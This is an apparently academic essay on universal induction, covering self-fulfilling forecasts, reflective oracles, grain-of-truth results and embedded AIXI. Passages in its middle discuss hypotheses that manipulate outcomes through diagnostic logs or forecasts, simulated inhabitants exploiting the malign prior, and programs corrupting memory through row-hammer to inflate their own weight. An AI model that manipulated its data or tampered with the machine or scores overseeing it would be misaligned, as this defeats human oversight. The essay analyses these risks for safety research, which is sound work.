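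Demski draws a comparison with evolution. He imagines a gene that makes its carriers release a toxic gas, which harms the whole population but harms the carriers slightly less. The gene spreads while the population declines. In principle, this can continue until the population goes extinct, though nothing in a mixture corresponds to extinction.

The comparison has some mathematical basis, since Bayes' rule has the same form as the replicator equation, which describes how natural selection changes the shares of different types in a large population. A hypothesis's weight corresponds to a type's share, the probability it gave to the data corresponds to the type's fitness, and the mixture's probability for the data corresponds to average fitness. Harper and Shalizi independently noticed this in 2009, as Iacovacci (2026) recounts in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*.

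Bayesian updating is ordinarily an especially simple kind of selection because, as Shalizi explains in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), the fitness of a hypothesis does not depend on its weight in the mixture. The general replicator equation allows such dependence, so *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian inference as a special case. When predictions influence outcomes, fitness can depend on the weights, since the weights determine the forecast, the forecast affects the outcome, and the outcome determines which hypotheses were fit.

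Iacovacci proves that selection never lowers average fitness if each type's fitness stays constant and there are no mutations. The change from one generation to the next equals the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. Once fitness depends on the types' shares, the theorem no longer applies and average fitness can fall, which in a mixture means worse predictions. Shalizi's convergence results rely on the related assumption that a hypothesis's average performance settles down in the long run. He remarks that it is hard to see how Bayesian updating could work if past performance were no guide to the future.

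Iacovacci points out that the analogy covers selection but not mutation, and that many kinds of proportional growth obey the same equation without being inference. The lack of mutation matters little here, because the mixture in universal induction contains every program from the start, including any that would benefit from spoiling other programs' predictions.

### Demski's example, with numbers

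Demski's example gives the hypotheses a second way to affect the world. A Bayesian predictor contains a large, fixed set of hypotheses. Each one is officially limited to outputting predictions, but it can also write entries, such as a stock tip, to a diagnostic log. People read this log and pay more attention to entries from the more probable hypotheses. An unofficial route like this from a program to the world is called a side channel.

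A hypothesis gains weight when its entry causes an event that it alone predicts. Making the world more regular is not enough, because if an entry turns an uncertain event into one that every hypothesis predicts correctly, no hypothesis gains weight relative to the others.

In an invented example, a hypothesis with 1% of the weight writes a tip and gives a 90% probability to a jump in some share price. All the other hypotheses give the jump 1%, which would have been correct without the tip. If the tip has the intended effect, the jump now has a 90% chance. The hypothesis's expected loss rises from 0.08 bits to 0.47 because the price is less predictable, but the mixture's rises to about 5.2 bits. The hypothesis's weight rises from 1% to 48% if the jump occurs and falls to 0.1% if it doesn't. The logarithm of its weight rises on average as long as the jump follows the tip more than about 37%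 of the time.

Demski concludes that such a system would eventually be dominated by hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the system as a whole, provided some hypothesis in it can predict them. The example supports the first step of this argument better than the last. After a second successful tip, the author has 99% of the weight, and the mixture itself gives the next jump an 89% chance. The events continue, but the mixture now expects them, so further tips add almost nothing to the author's weight.

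Several such hypotheses could repeatedly lose and regain weight, each losing it when an event predicted by a rival occurs and regaining it when its own predicted event occurs. Over a long run, this manipulation can make the mixture at most about as bad as random guessing, because the loss bound also applies to the program that gives every bit a probability of one half.

Another weakness is that Bayes' rule updates a program's weight according to how well it predicted the jump, so a program that predicted the jump equally well without writing the tip gains by the same factor. Universal induction contains many programs with identical predictions, and some of those that write no tip may be shorter and so have more prior weight.

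The effect can still be harmful, because log loss doesn't measure harm. Demski compares his example to a prediction market on how long public figures will live. Deaths are easier to cause than to predict, so the market pays people for betting on a death and then causing it. The bettor needs to succeed only once, and the loss bound easily allows one surprise.

### Does it take a schemer?

One reader of Demski's post objected that a hypothesis can't "want" a better score, because in probability theory a hypothesis is just an event, and events don't do anything. Demski answered that in a working system each hypothesis may be a piece of code that does things as it runs. By "want" he meant only that code with certain effects tends to end up with more weight.

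A hypothesis can gain influence through selection, without choosing its predictions for their effects. The program that always predicts 90% for the committee has no model of the committee or the mixture, and it would print the same number even if nobody used its predictions. It gained influence through Bayesian updating after a lucky vote. The search over learning methods that Treutlein and Hudson describe selects in the same way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives population-based training as a working example from machine learning. This method runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth.

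It is less clear whether blind selection could also produce Demski's log-writers, and his readers disagreed. One thought the strategy might be so complicated that only a deliberately deceptive program would find it, or simple enough that a program could find it by writing to the log at random. Another doubted the second possibility, because random entries make the data harder to predict and it wasn't clear why the program writing them would gain. The first replied that the program gains if it can predict its own random entries better than its rivals can, but conceded that this works only if the entries are part of the data. If they affect the data through a person who reads them, the program has to predict how that person will react.

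That concession considerably narrows the case for accidental manipulation through logs. It doesn't affect the case for manipulation through the announced forecast, which can happen without any planning by the program if its prediction becomes more accurate as the program's weight grows.

If a program simulates a world with intelligent inhabitants, however, they could choose their predictions for the effects those predictions would have. They could predict accurately until their program had enough weight, then use that weight to bring about an outcome they cared about more than their score. Selection alone involves no such planning, although it may happen to keep a program that deviates from accurate prediction at a convenient moment.

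Another reader questioned whether winning by steering the data is always a fault. Some learning systems choose which data to collect next, and parts of the system might compete to be tested on data they predict well. But a part that predicts those data well usually captures something true about their source. The result looks pathological only if the part itself caused the fact it predicts.

### Influence outside the forecast

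The sharpest objection to Demski's example was that it describes a bad implementation, with "players" instead of hypotheses. Demski replied that side channels are hard to avoid, since diagnostic logs are useful and even a brain leaks electrical signals that an EEG can pick up. He added that hypotheses can also affect the world without a side channel, through decisions that people base on the forecast, although the results are messier. He accepted that the argument doesn't apply to a fixed dataset that hypotheses have no opportunity to influence.

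Influence through the forecast follows from the mathematics. If the mixture's probabilities are announced to an audience that responds to them, each hypothesis has leverage $f'(p)wd$, however the probabilities are computed. A side channel exists only if a machine physically runs the programs. The formula for universal induction has no log, memory chips or running time, but a physical implementation of a computable approximation, such as cut-off induction, has all three.

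In a later post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski lists manipulation of hardware as a separate danger. A program might exploit a security hole, or use a "row-hammer" attack, which reads some memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. He borrows the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's distinction between a "Cartesian" harmful program, which keeps to the intended inputs and outputs, and a "non-Cartesian" one, which acts through other channels.

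Requiring programs to earn influence by predicting correctly does not protect against programs that tamper with the machine running them. An approximation that tries every program of up to 30 bits runs up to about two billion programs, including those with negligible weight, on the same hardware. A program that corrupts the machine's memory could change the announced forecast, or its own recorded weight, without having predicted anything correctly. People reading a log may ignore a hypothesis because it is improbable, but a program's low weight does not reduce the electrical disturbance it causes in memory.

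## Can a program that simulates the world include the predictor?

For a predictor that receives its data from a camera, the most natural hypothesis is a program that simulates the whole world. If the world contains the predictor, a complete simulation must include the predictor too, and could then compute in advance how each forecast would change the data. No such program exists for exact universal induction, and although one exists for computable approximations, it takes longer to run than the approximation allows.

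### A box that no program can imitate

The box from the first section emits whichever bit the mixture gave lower probability, so the mixture loses at least 1 bit per step. If some program of $K$ bits printed the box's output, the loss bound would limit the mixture's total loss to $K$ bits, but the mixture loses more than that in $K+1$ steps. This diagonal argument shows that no program prints the box's output.

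Programs that assign probabilities also fail, as the first section showed. The box is deterministic, yet no program in the mixture predicts its output much better than chance.

When the predictor is computable, as in Putnam's version, a program can print the sequence that defeats it, and that sequence may be very simple. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a predictor that always announces 50%. If ties produce a 0, the sequence that defeats it is an endless string of 0s. Laplace's rule of succession is a more sensible predictor. It estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. Always choosing the bit that is less likely under this rule, with ties again producing a 0, gives 010101 and so on. The pattern is simple, but the rule never gives the next bit a probability above 50%.

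### Could a larger class of hypotheses contain the predictor?

Sterkenburg presents Putnam's argument as saying that a universal predictor should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but that no predictor can do both. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to get around this by relaxing what counts as computable. Their class includes every hypothesis whose probabilities for whole strings a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. This class contains the mixture itself, because running more programs for longer can only raise the estimate of $\xi(x)$. Universal induction may therefore seem to have a hypothesis for itself.

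But the box responds to forecasts, and a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg proves that no computer can approximate the forecasts from below.

Suppose a program could compute estimates of the predictor's probabilities that only rise toward the true values. A second program could then feed the predictor 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passes 50%. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor would learn it. Since the estimates only rise, the true probability must be above 50% as well. The second program then feeds the predictor a 0 and repeats the procedure forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should learn it. But it never does, because it gives a 1 a probability above 50% just before every 0. This contradiction shows that no program can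 compute such estimates.

More powerful machines don't help either. Sterkenburg notes that these two constructions between them defeat universal predictors at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks uncomputable problems by difficulty.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains that a predictor needs more computing power than an environment to find out what that environment will do. A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs can't solve it for programs that use the same device. A weaker device, which reports a program's output correctly if there is one and may answer either 0 or 1 if the program runs forever, also fails, because a program could call the device to predict its own output and then return the opposite. The predictor's hypotheses therefore can't include environments that contain equally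 powerful predictors. The paper treats this as a fundamental flaw because the real world does contain such predictors.

Therefore, no program can simulate a world that runs exact universal induction, but a program may still predict the *data* in such a world. If nobody reads the forecasts, the predictor might not affect anything the camera sees, and a short program could leave it out. In the box example, a program that leaves out the predictor fails to predict the data.

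### A predictor with a time limit

Any predictor people can build is computable, so exact universal induction may be the wrong case to worry about. Cut-off induction, from the first section, is a computable alternative. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a version in which all programs of some fixed length $N$ that finish within $T$ steps start with equal weights. This still favours simple programs, because a program that needs only $k$ bits appears $2^{N-k}$ times in the list, once for each setting of the remaining $N-k$ bits, so its total weight is about $2^{-k}$.

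A program that imitated the box by running this predictor would far exceed the time limit, as explained in the first section. Suppose $N$ is 30 and $T$ is a million steps per prediction. There are about a billion programs of 30 bits, so the predictor may need $10^{15}$ steps to make one prediction. A hypothesis that simulated a world containing this predictor would have to run those $10^{15}$ steps, and simulate the rest of the world, in a million steps.

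Raising the limit to $10^{15}$ steps doesn't help, because the predictor would then need up to $10^{24}$. Whatever the limit for each hypothesis, the predictor can take about $2^N$ times as long. The simulation would also contain itself, since the simulated predictor has to run every program on its list, including the one that simulates it.

This regress rules out only direct simulation. The diagonal argument shows that no admitted program can predict the box's first 31 bits with certainty, even without running the predictor. Every admitted program starts with a weight of at least $2^{-30}$, so if one of them got those bits right with certainty, the mixture would have lost at most 30 bits, but against the box it has lost at least 31.

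A bigger predictor that allowed longer programs and, say, $10^{16}$ steps could include the smaller predictor's box in its list, and would soon predict the box perfectly. But it would fail in the same way against its own box. Two equally powerful predictors also have trouble predicting each other, because neither can run the other within its own limits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the resulting infinite recursion between two agents, in which each predicts the other while accounting for the other's predictions of it.

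### What a time limit lets through

A time limit also excludes most full simulations of a universe, with or without a predictor inside. Another comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that simulating our own universe is a very inefficient way to predict the next bit from a camera. A glass of water holds nearly $10^{25}$ molecules, so a program limited to $10^{15}$ steps could not update each of them even once. The remaining programs are compact rules that predict only the data and skip almost everything else in the world.

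The commenter who proposed cut-off induction was content with this, because most science outside particle physics also consists of finding approximations that are easy to compute, and because the loss bound guarantees that the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best rule that fits the limits. The critic replied that scientists judge a theory by its own complexity and ignore the complexity of the approximations they use to apply it. He added that it is harder to know how the hypotheses will behave on new data if they aren't meant to describe reality.

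He also suspected that a brute-force search over programs would find another inductor (a program that itself learns from the data) with a better prior. The proposer doubted this, because running a rule inside an inductor takes more bits than running the rule directly. The critic answered that a description of even a moderately complex world can easily be longer than an inductor.

Some invented numbers show when each of them would be right. Suppose the best direct rule for the data takes 5,000 bits, so the mixture may lose up to 5,000 bits before it learns the rule. An 800-bit inductor that weighs rules exactly as the outer mixture does would also need up to 5,000 bits to learn it. Its total is 5,800, which is 800 more than the direct rule. But if the inductor's prior suits this world better and it needs only 4,000 bits, its total is 4,800, which is 200 less than the direct rule.

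The inductor's prior has to be better by more than the inductor's own length. It also has to search quickly, because it must fit inside a time limit that the outer predictor itself vastly exceeds. Nothing in the loss bound prevents this, and nothing in it shows that such inductors are common. (Whether the bound excludes inductors with goals of their own is a question for a later section.)

### Reasoning about a predictor without running it

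People often predict things they can't simulate, and the inhabitants of a simulated world might likewise predict a predictor without simulating it. The malign-prior argument depends on this, because it holds that such inhabitants would choose their program's predictions to influence whoever uses the universal prior. To do that, they need to know something about how that person will use it.

One critic of the argument objected that the inhabitants live inside a program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses the exact prior. They can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to one that evolves galaxies and civilisations before it prints anything. The critic concluded that the inhabitants can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it,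 and can't influence the practical predictors they are able to reason about.

Timing is another difficulty, even if the substitute's list includes the inhabitants' own program. If the inhabitants simulate the people who use the substitute, their simulation eventually contains a copy of their own world, which runs slower than the original. By the time the copy reaches the moment when someone reads its output, that moment is long past for the inhabitants, so they would have to guess ahead. The critic allowed that some guesses might be easy, such as that an output channel used once will be used again. Deciding what to say through it would be much harder, since this could require forecasting the distant future of another world.

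A defender of the argument replied that a person can often understand a process well enough to influence it without being able to run it. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals officials will use to decide whom to trust, and tailor their behaviour to those signals, without building a copy of the government. Another participant pointed out that the other nine experts can do this too, so the first has to predict them as well. The experts are then competing with each other, but the most skilful may still win.

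The defender also thought the computability problem came only from the idealisation. A mixture over a finite set of programs that always halt is computable, and it could still include worlds with clever inhabitants. He accepted one real condition, that a manipulative hypothesis must use a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that runs it. If the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing time, no hypothesis could outdo it.

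The critic's deeper worry was about approximations that contain approximations. If each program contained an exact universal prior, the self-reference would close in a single loop. But if each contains a substitute, the substitute's own programs contain a coarser substitute, and so on. The forecast at the top depends on the whole chain, and it isn't obvious that the errors stay small. He compared this to the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft wing, which an engineer can't ignore because it changes the forces on the whole wing. The defender's counterexample was a chess program that works quite well even though it looks only a few moves ahead and treats all later moves as random.

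The response functions from the second section make the disagreement more precise, at least in a toy version where each predictor in the chain announces a single probability. The innermost predictor makes a crude guess. Each predictor further out applies $f$ once to the forecast of the one inside it, and so correctly works out what would happen if the world responded to that forecast.

| Response to the forecast | Two innermost guesses | Forecasts five levels out |
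|---|---|---|
| $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$ | 0% and 100% | 58% and 61% |
| Committee of three | 40% and 60% | 3% and 97% |
| Steep contrarian response | 0% and 100% | 100% and 0% |

In the first row the slope is one half, so each level halves the error, and even the worst possible guesses end up close to the fixed point of 60%. The defender had this kind of case in mind. With the committee, a moderate difference in the innermost guess decides the outcome. With the steep response, a sixth level would reverse both forecasts again, so the forecasts depend on whether the number of levels is odd or even. Nobody has shown which of these cases a chain of approximate universal predictors would resemble. The toy version suggests that the answer depends on how strongly the world responds to forecasts, and that better approximation at the top doesn't help if the response magnifies errors at the bottom.

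### Approximations that never come to agree

Simulated inhabitants would also have to know *which* approximation someone else was using. The exact universal predictors offer some reassurance here. They differ in their choice of universal machine, but Neth explains that if one of them draws the data from its own probabilities, the others' forecasts converge to its forecasts with probability 1. (The sequences on which they never agree exist, as the first section noted, but have total probability zero.)

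Computable approximations don't have this guarantee. Putnam's argument implies that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then their predictions need not agree. For example, a predictor that always gives the next bit a 50% chance of being zero assigns probability zero to an endless run of zeros. Another computable predictor might initially give that run a probability of one half. On a run of zeros, the second predictor's probability for the next zero soon approaches one, while the first's stays at 50%.

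Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that more data can increase disagreement between priors. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must give some probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards the greatest possible disagreement.

Neth presents this as a dilemma for supporters of universal induction. They answer the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary by saying that all choices converge, and the objection that nobody can compute the predictions by saying that people can approximate them. But the approximations needn't converge, so the second answer undermines the first. One could require all acceptable approximations to agree on what is impossible, but they would then share a blind spot, which universal induction was supposed to avoid.

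A supporter might say that the exact prior expresses their real beliefs and the approximation is just a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable beliefs, since whatever it represents and acts on seems to be computable.

The dilemma shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that approximations in actual use will disagree. The lack of a guarantee still matters to anyone trying to predict an unknown predictor. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method, someone could choose a universal machine and finite limits that make that method count as an approximation of universal induction. Simulated inhabitants who knew only that a distant civilisation used "an approximation" would therefore know almost nothing about its forecasts. They would also need reasons to expect a particular machine and particular limits.

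### When the predictor also acts

An agent that learns about the world from a mixture and acts in it also affects the data it predicts. AIXI, in its original form, avoids modelling itself by treating its actions as inputs from outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't expect the game to be simulating the player.

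They study the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It applies universal induction to a single sequence of its alternating actions and observations, so its hypotheses have to explain the actions as well as the observations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture of these hypotheses.

That last step takes the actions outside the hypothesis class. The mixture would cover a history whose actions were sampled from the mixture's own predictions. But joint AIXI picks the best action, which is harder to compute than anything a hypothesis in the class can compute. The true history therefore comes from a process that the mixture doesn't contain, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply. Since little is known about such actions, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

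Their test environment is very simple. Each action is a bit, and the environment returns the same bit as the observation. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because it judges hypotheses only by how well they predict the observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that some sequence of actions prevents joint AIXI's mixture from ever becoming reliably certain that the next observation will match the last action. They prove this by adapting the theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane from the first section. Joint AIXI's mixture also reweights hypotheses by how well they predicted the actions, so a program that predicts the environment perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the agent badly.

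Some programs print a few bits and then stop, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The rescaling mentioned in the first section fixes the failure in this environment, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The original mixture therefore assigned the missing probability to there being no next bit, which is a milder failure than predicting the wrong bit.

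It is an open problem whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat it. They proved that a bad sequence of actions exists, but an agent pursuing reward may never produce one. The actions would fall inside the hypothesis class if the agent and its hypotheses could all consult the same reflective oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this approach to construct agents with beliefs about universes that contain them.

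## How can a universal predictor reason consistently about its own predictions?

No program in the mixture can imitate the box that emits the less likely bit, because none can compute the predictor's next prediction. A reflective oracle would give every program access to that prediction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines such an oracle and proves that it involves no contradiction.

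The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program may flip coins and query the same oracle, including about the program itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. It may answer at random, with any odds, only if the probability is exactly $p$.

### Two programs that ask about themselves

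A program called Contrarian queries a reflective oracle about whether Contrarian will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so that Contrarian outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $1-a$ were above one half, the oracle would have to return yes every time, and Contrarian would never output 1. If $1-a$ were below one half, the oracle would have to return no every time, and Contrarian would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $1-a$ must equal one half, and every reflective oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal probability.

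A program can't make the oracle inconsistent by querying it repeatedly. Suppose a program submits the same question about itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. It again outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, but the oracle now answers yes about 29% of the time, because the probability of two independent "no" answers is $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$.

Conformist makes the same query as Contrarian but does what the answer predicts, so it outputs 1 with probability $a$. If the oracle always answers yes, Conformist always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. If the oracle always answers no, Conformist never outputs 1, and the answer is again correct. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, Conformist outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to randomize in that case. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 for $a$ are therefore all consistent, and nothing in the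 program determines which one holds.

The proof that such an oracle exists extends the fixed-point argument for public forecasts. A response that drops from 1 to 0 at $p=1/2$ has no fixed point, because its graph jumps over the line $f(p)=p$. Randomising at the threshold fills the gap with a vertical segment, which crosses the line. The general proof randomises in this way for all questions at once. The oracle's answers determine what the programs output, which in turn determines which answers are allowed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's that permits vertical segments, guarantees that some set of answers is consistent with the outputs it produces.

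### A predictor among its own hypotheses

With an oracle, a program can measure another program's probabilities without running it. It queries the oracle on whether the probability is above 1/2, then on whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Twenty queries determine the probability to within a millionth.

This also works for programs that sometimes run forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50% and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer as if the probability of a 1 were some definite number between 30% and 50%. Every program therefore gives a forecast whose probabilities add up to 100%.

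Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build a reflective version of universal induction. It draws a program at random according to the prior weights and keeps it with probability equal to the probability the program gives to the data so far. It repeats this until it keeps a program, which then produces the next bit. Programs that fit the data badly are rarely kept, so the chance that the next bit is a 1 equals the mixture's forecast, as Bayes' rule requires. The procedure is itself a program with access to the oracle, so the hypotheses can query the oracle about it.

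They prove that this predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can produce, including the box. A made-up example shows how the predictor learns the box's behavior. Suppose the program describing the box has weight $w$, and all the other hypotheses together give the next bit a 70% chance of being a 1. If the box emits a 1 with probability $b$, the forecast must equal $wb + 0.7(1-w)$. The last column shows the box from the first section that emits the *more* likely bit.

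| Weight of the box's program | Less-likely box: forecast | Less-likely box: actual probability | More-likely box: consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0% | 73% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 42%, 50% or 82% |
| 90% | 50% | 48% | 7%, 50% or 97% |

When the less-likely box's program has a weight of 10%, the other hypotheses keep the forecast probability of a 1 above one half, so the box emits a 0. The program predicted this with certainty, so its weight rises to 27% after a single bit. Once the weight is large enough, the only consistent forecast is exactly 50%, and the box's output becomes random. The actual probability of a 1 then approaches 50% as the program gains weight. The predictor still loses a bit per round, but so does every other predictor, because the sequence is now a series of coin tosses.

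This construction needs weights that a program can calculate to any desired precision. The usual weights, $2^{-K}$, don't qualify, since a computer can only approximate them from below, according to a comment under *single bit reflective oracles are enough*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that works with these weights. Its program uses its own source code to query the oracle for the probability it has assigned to the data so far, then divides by that number to get its next forecast. The result may differ slightly from the exact mixture, but it has the same dominance property and therefore the same loss bound.

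### Players who predict each other

Game theorists had long faced a version of this problem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player tries to choose by running the other's program, neither program finishes.

In the original oracle paper, each player instead asks the oracle one question. For a choice between actions 0 and 1, with expected payoffs $u_0$ and $u_1$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the player asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(u_1-u_0+1)$ is more likely than not to output 1. This probability exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the player can take the action the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomise, and so may the player. Such players always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better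 by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

For every Nash equilibrium, there is also some oracle that makes the players choose it. Consider two drivers who meet on a narrow road and are safe if they both keep left or both keep right. Both of these are equilibria. A third is for each driver to toss a coin, which makes them collide half the time. The three cases differ only in the oracle, since in each one the drivers reason flawlessly and know each other's exact probabilities.

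These players know the game and each other's programs. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who must learn each other's strategies. They proved that play in a repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player starts with a grain of truth, meaning that it assigns positive probability to what the others actually do. But a player's best strategy depends on its beliefs and may fall outside the set of strategies that the other players consider possible. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that avoids this.

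*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein, uses the set of all strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. Its agents don't need to know the game. They use Thompson sampling, in which they pick one hypothesis at random according to its current weight, act for a while as if it were true, then pick again. The randomness makes them explore enough to learn, and they converge to approximate Nash equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later judged that the 2016 paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, in which players simply maximise expected payoff. They supplied a solution for repeated games whose rules are known.

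Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution existed. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that every randomising strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions to which the original gives a reasonable probability. This assumption fails for the reflective set, which contains a strategy that queries the oracle at step $t$ about the $t$-th program on a list and does the opposite. This strategy therefore differs from every deterministic program at some step.

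Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different obstacle. Rational players randomise only when two actions have exactly equal value, and small random changes to the payoffs would almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle completes the forecasts of programs that never finish, and that how it does so can affect the mixture enough to make two values exactly equal. This is mathematically possible, but it means the players' indifference can come from the oracle instead of from anything they have learned.

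The same tools apply to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. It chooses its next action by assuming that its later actions will follow its learned model of its own behaviour, so it does not have to plan them. Its inventors assumed that its true behaviour was among the policies in that model, but they did not find a set of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds for the reflective set. The earlier argument that Self-AIXI ends up acting optimally needs a further technical condition, which nobody has established for any set of policies and environments.

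*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this approach to agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agents themselves. The oracle gives these agents consistent predictions of one another, but the predictions alone don't determine how they behave. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior gives it more probability. An agent's own choice is therefore evidence about the other's. An agent that treats its choices as evidence cooperates with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The players in the original oracle paper consider only what their actions cause, so they would defect.

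### Hypotheses built from the forecasts

Kusum returns to pure prediction and asks what follows from having the predictor in its own class. The starting point is a closure result. Take any rule that a program can apply to the predictor's forecasts, such as "announce ten points more than the predictor does". The rule gives a new hypothesis, and that hypothesis is always in the class already. Let $\nu$ be such a hypothesis and $K_\xi(\nu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it from the forecasts. Then, on every sequence,

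$$\text{loss of the predictor} \le \text{loss of } \nu + K_\xi(\nu) + C \text{ bits},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the predictor and on the programming language. Ordinary universal induction has no such guarantee, because its hypotheses can't compute its forecasts.

The guarantee applies to the response functions of the second section, although Kusum doesn't discuss them. Suppose people respond to a forecast $p$ so that the event has probability $f(p)$, and a program can compute $f$. Then the hypothesis that assigns the event probability $f(p)$ is built from the forecasts, and it is true. The predictor's total expected loss can exceed the true hypothesis's by only a fixed number of bits, so its forecasts must approach values where $f(p)=p$.

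A loss-minimising predictor does not behave this way. In the example where $f(p)=0.3+0.5p$, it announced 82% and the event happened 71% of the time. Each such forecast has an expected loss about 0.05 bits higher than the true probability would. If this excess loss is bounded by 1,000 bits in total, the reflective predictor could make at most about 19,000 such forecasts.

A rule often gives only a range of probabilities, such as a 60% to 80% chance that the next bit is a 1. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns such limits, which may change with the history, even if no program could produce the data. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies each forecast within the limits and moves any other forecast to the nearest limit. For example, it changes a forecast of 50% to 60%. Because the true probability lies within the limits, the move always brings the forecast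 closer to it. If the true probability is 70%, moving from 50% to 60% reduces the expected log loss by about 0.09 bits, and even at a true probability of 60% it reduces the loss by about 0.03 bits.

In general, correcting a forecast that is outside the limits by a distance $d$ saves at least $2d^2/\ln 2$ bits on average. The comparison hypothesis uses only the forecasts and the limits, so its total saving can't exceed $K+C$ bits, where $K$ is the description length of the limits. If $d_t$ is the distance at step $t$, then

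$$2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t d_t^2 \le (K+C)\ln 2.$$

An infinite sum can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so with probability 1 the forecasts approach the permitted range. If $K+C$ is 1,000 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than ten percentage points outside the range is at most about 35,000. Kusum extends the result to claims about the next $m$ bits together, with a bound roughly $m$ times as large.

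These totals barely constrain individual forecasts. Kusum builds another optimal predictor by rewriting infinitely many forecasts so that they encode every hypothesis in the class. The rewritten forecasts apply only after histories of zero or more 1s followed by a single 0. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change adds at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, to the total loss.

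### A rule for every second bit

We can test these ideas on the first section's sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) constructed such a sequence on which ordinary universal induction never becomes fully confident of the copies.

The construction exploits programs that print some bits and then stall. These programs keep part of the weight without predicting a next bit. The construction finds strings after which nearly all the weight belongs to stalled programs.

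For a given number $n$, an algorithm starts with the empty string $z$ and keeps improving its estimates of the probabilities that the predictor gives to $z$ followed by a 0 and to $z$ followed by a 1. Whenever one of these estimates exceeds $2^{-n}$, the algorithm appends the other bit to $z$ and continues. Each step excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so $z$ stops growing after fewer than $2^n$ steps. The two possible continuations then have a combined probability of at most $2^{1-n}$.

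But $z$ has a short description, because a program can carry out this procedure given $n$. After outputting the last bit, the program waits for an estimate that never arrives, so it is one of the stalled programs. For $n=40$, the continuations of $z$ have a combined probability of at most $2^{-39}$. Specifying the number 40 takes roughly 11 bits, so the predictor gives $z$ a probability of at least $2^{-11}$, ignoring constants. The probability it gives to any bit following $z$ is therefore at most about $2^{-28}$.

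Lattimore and colleagues join such strings end to end, choosing $n$ large enough each time to outweigh everything before it, and then write every bit twice. A program that stalls on the original string is easily converted into one that prints the doubled string and stalls just before a copy. At infinitely many copied bits, the predictor therefore assigns a fixed share of the probability to there being no next bit, which keeps its probability for the correct copy below 1 by at least a fixed margin.

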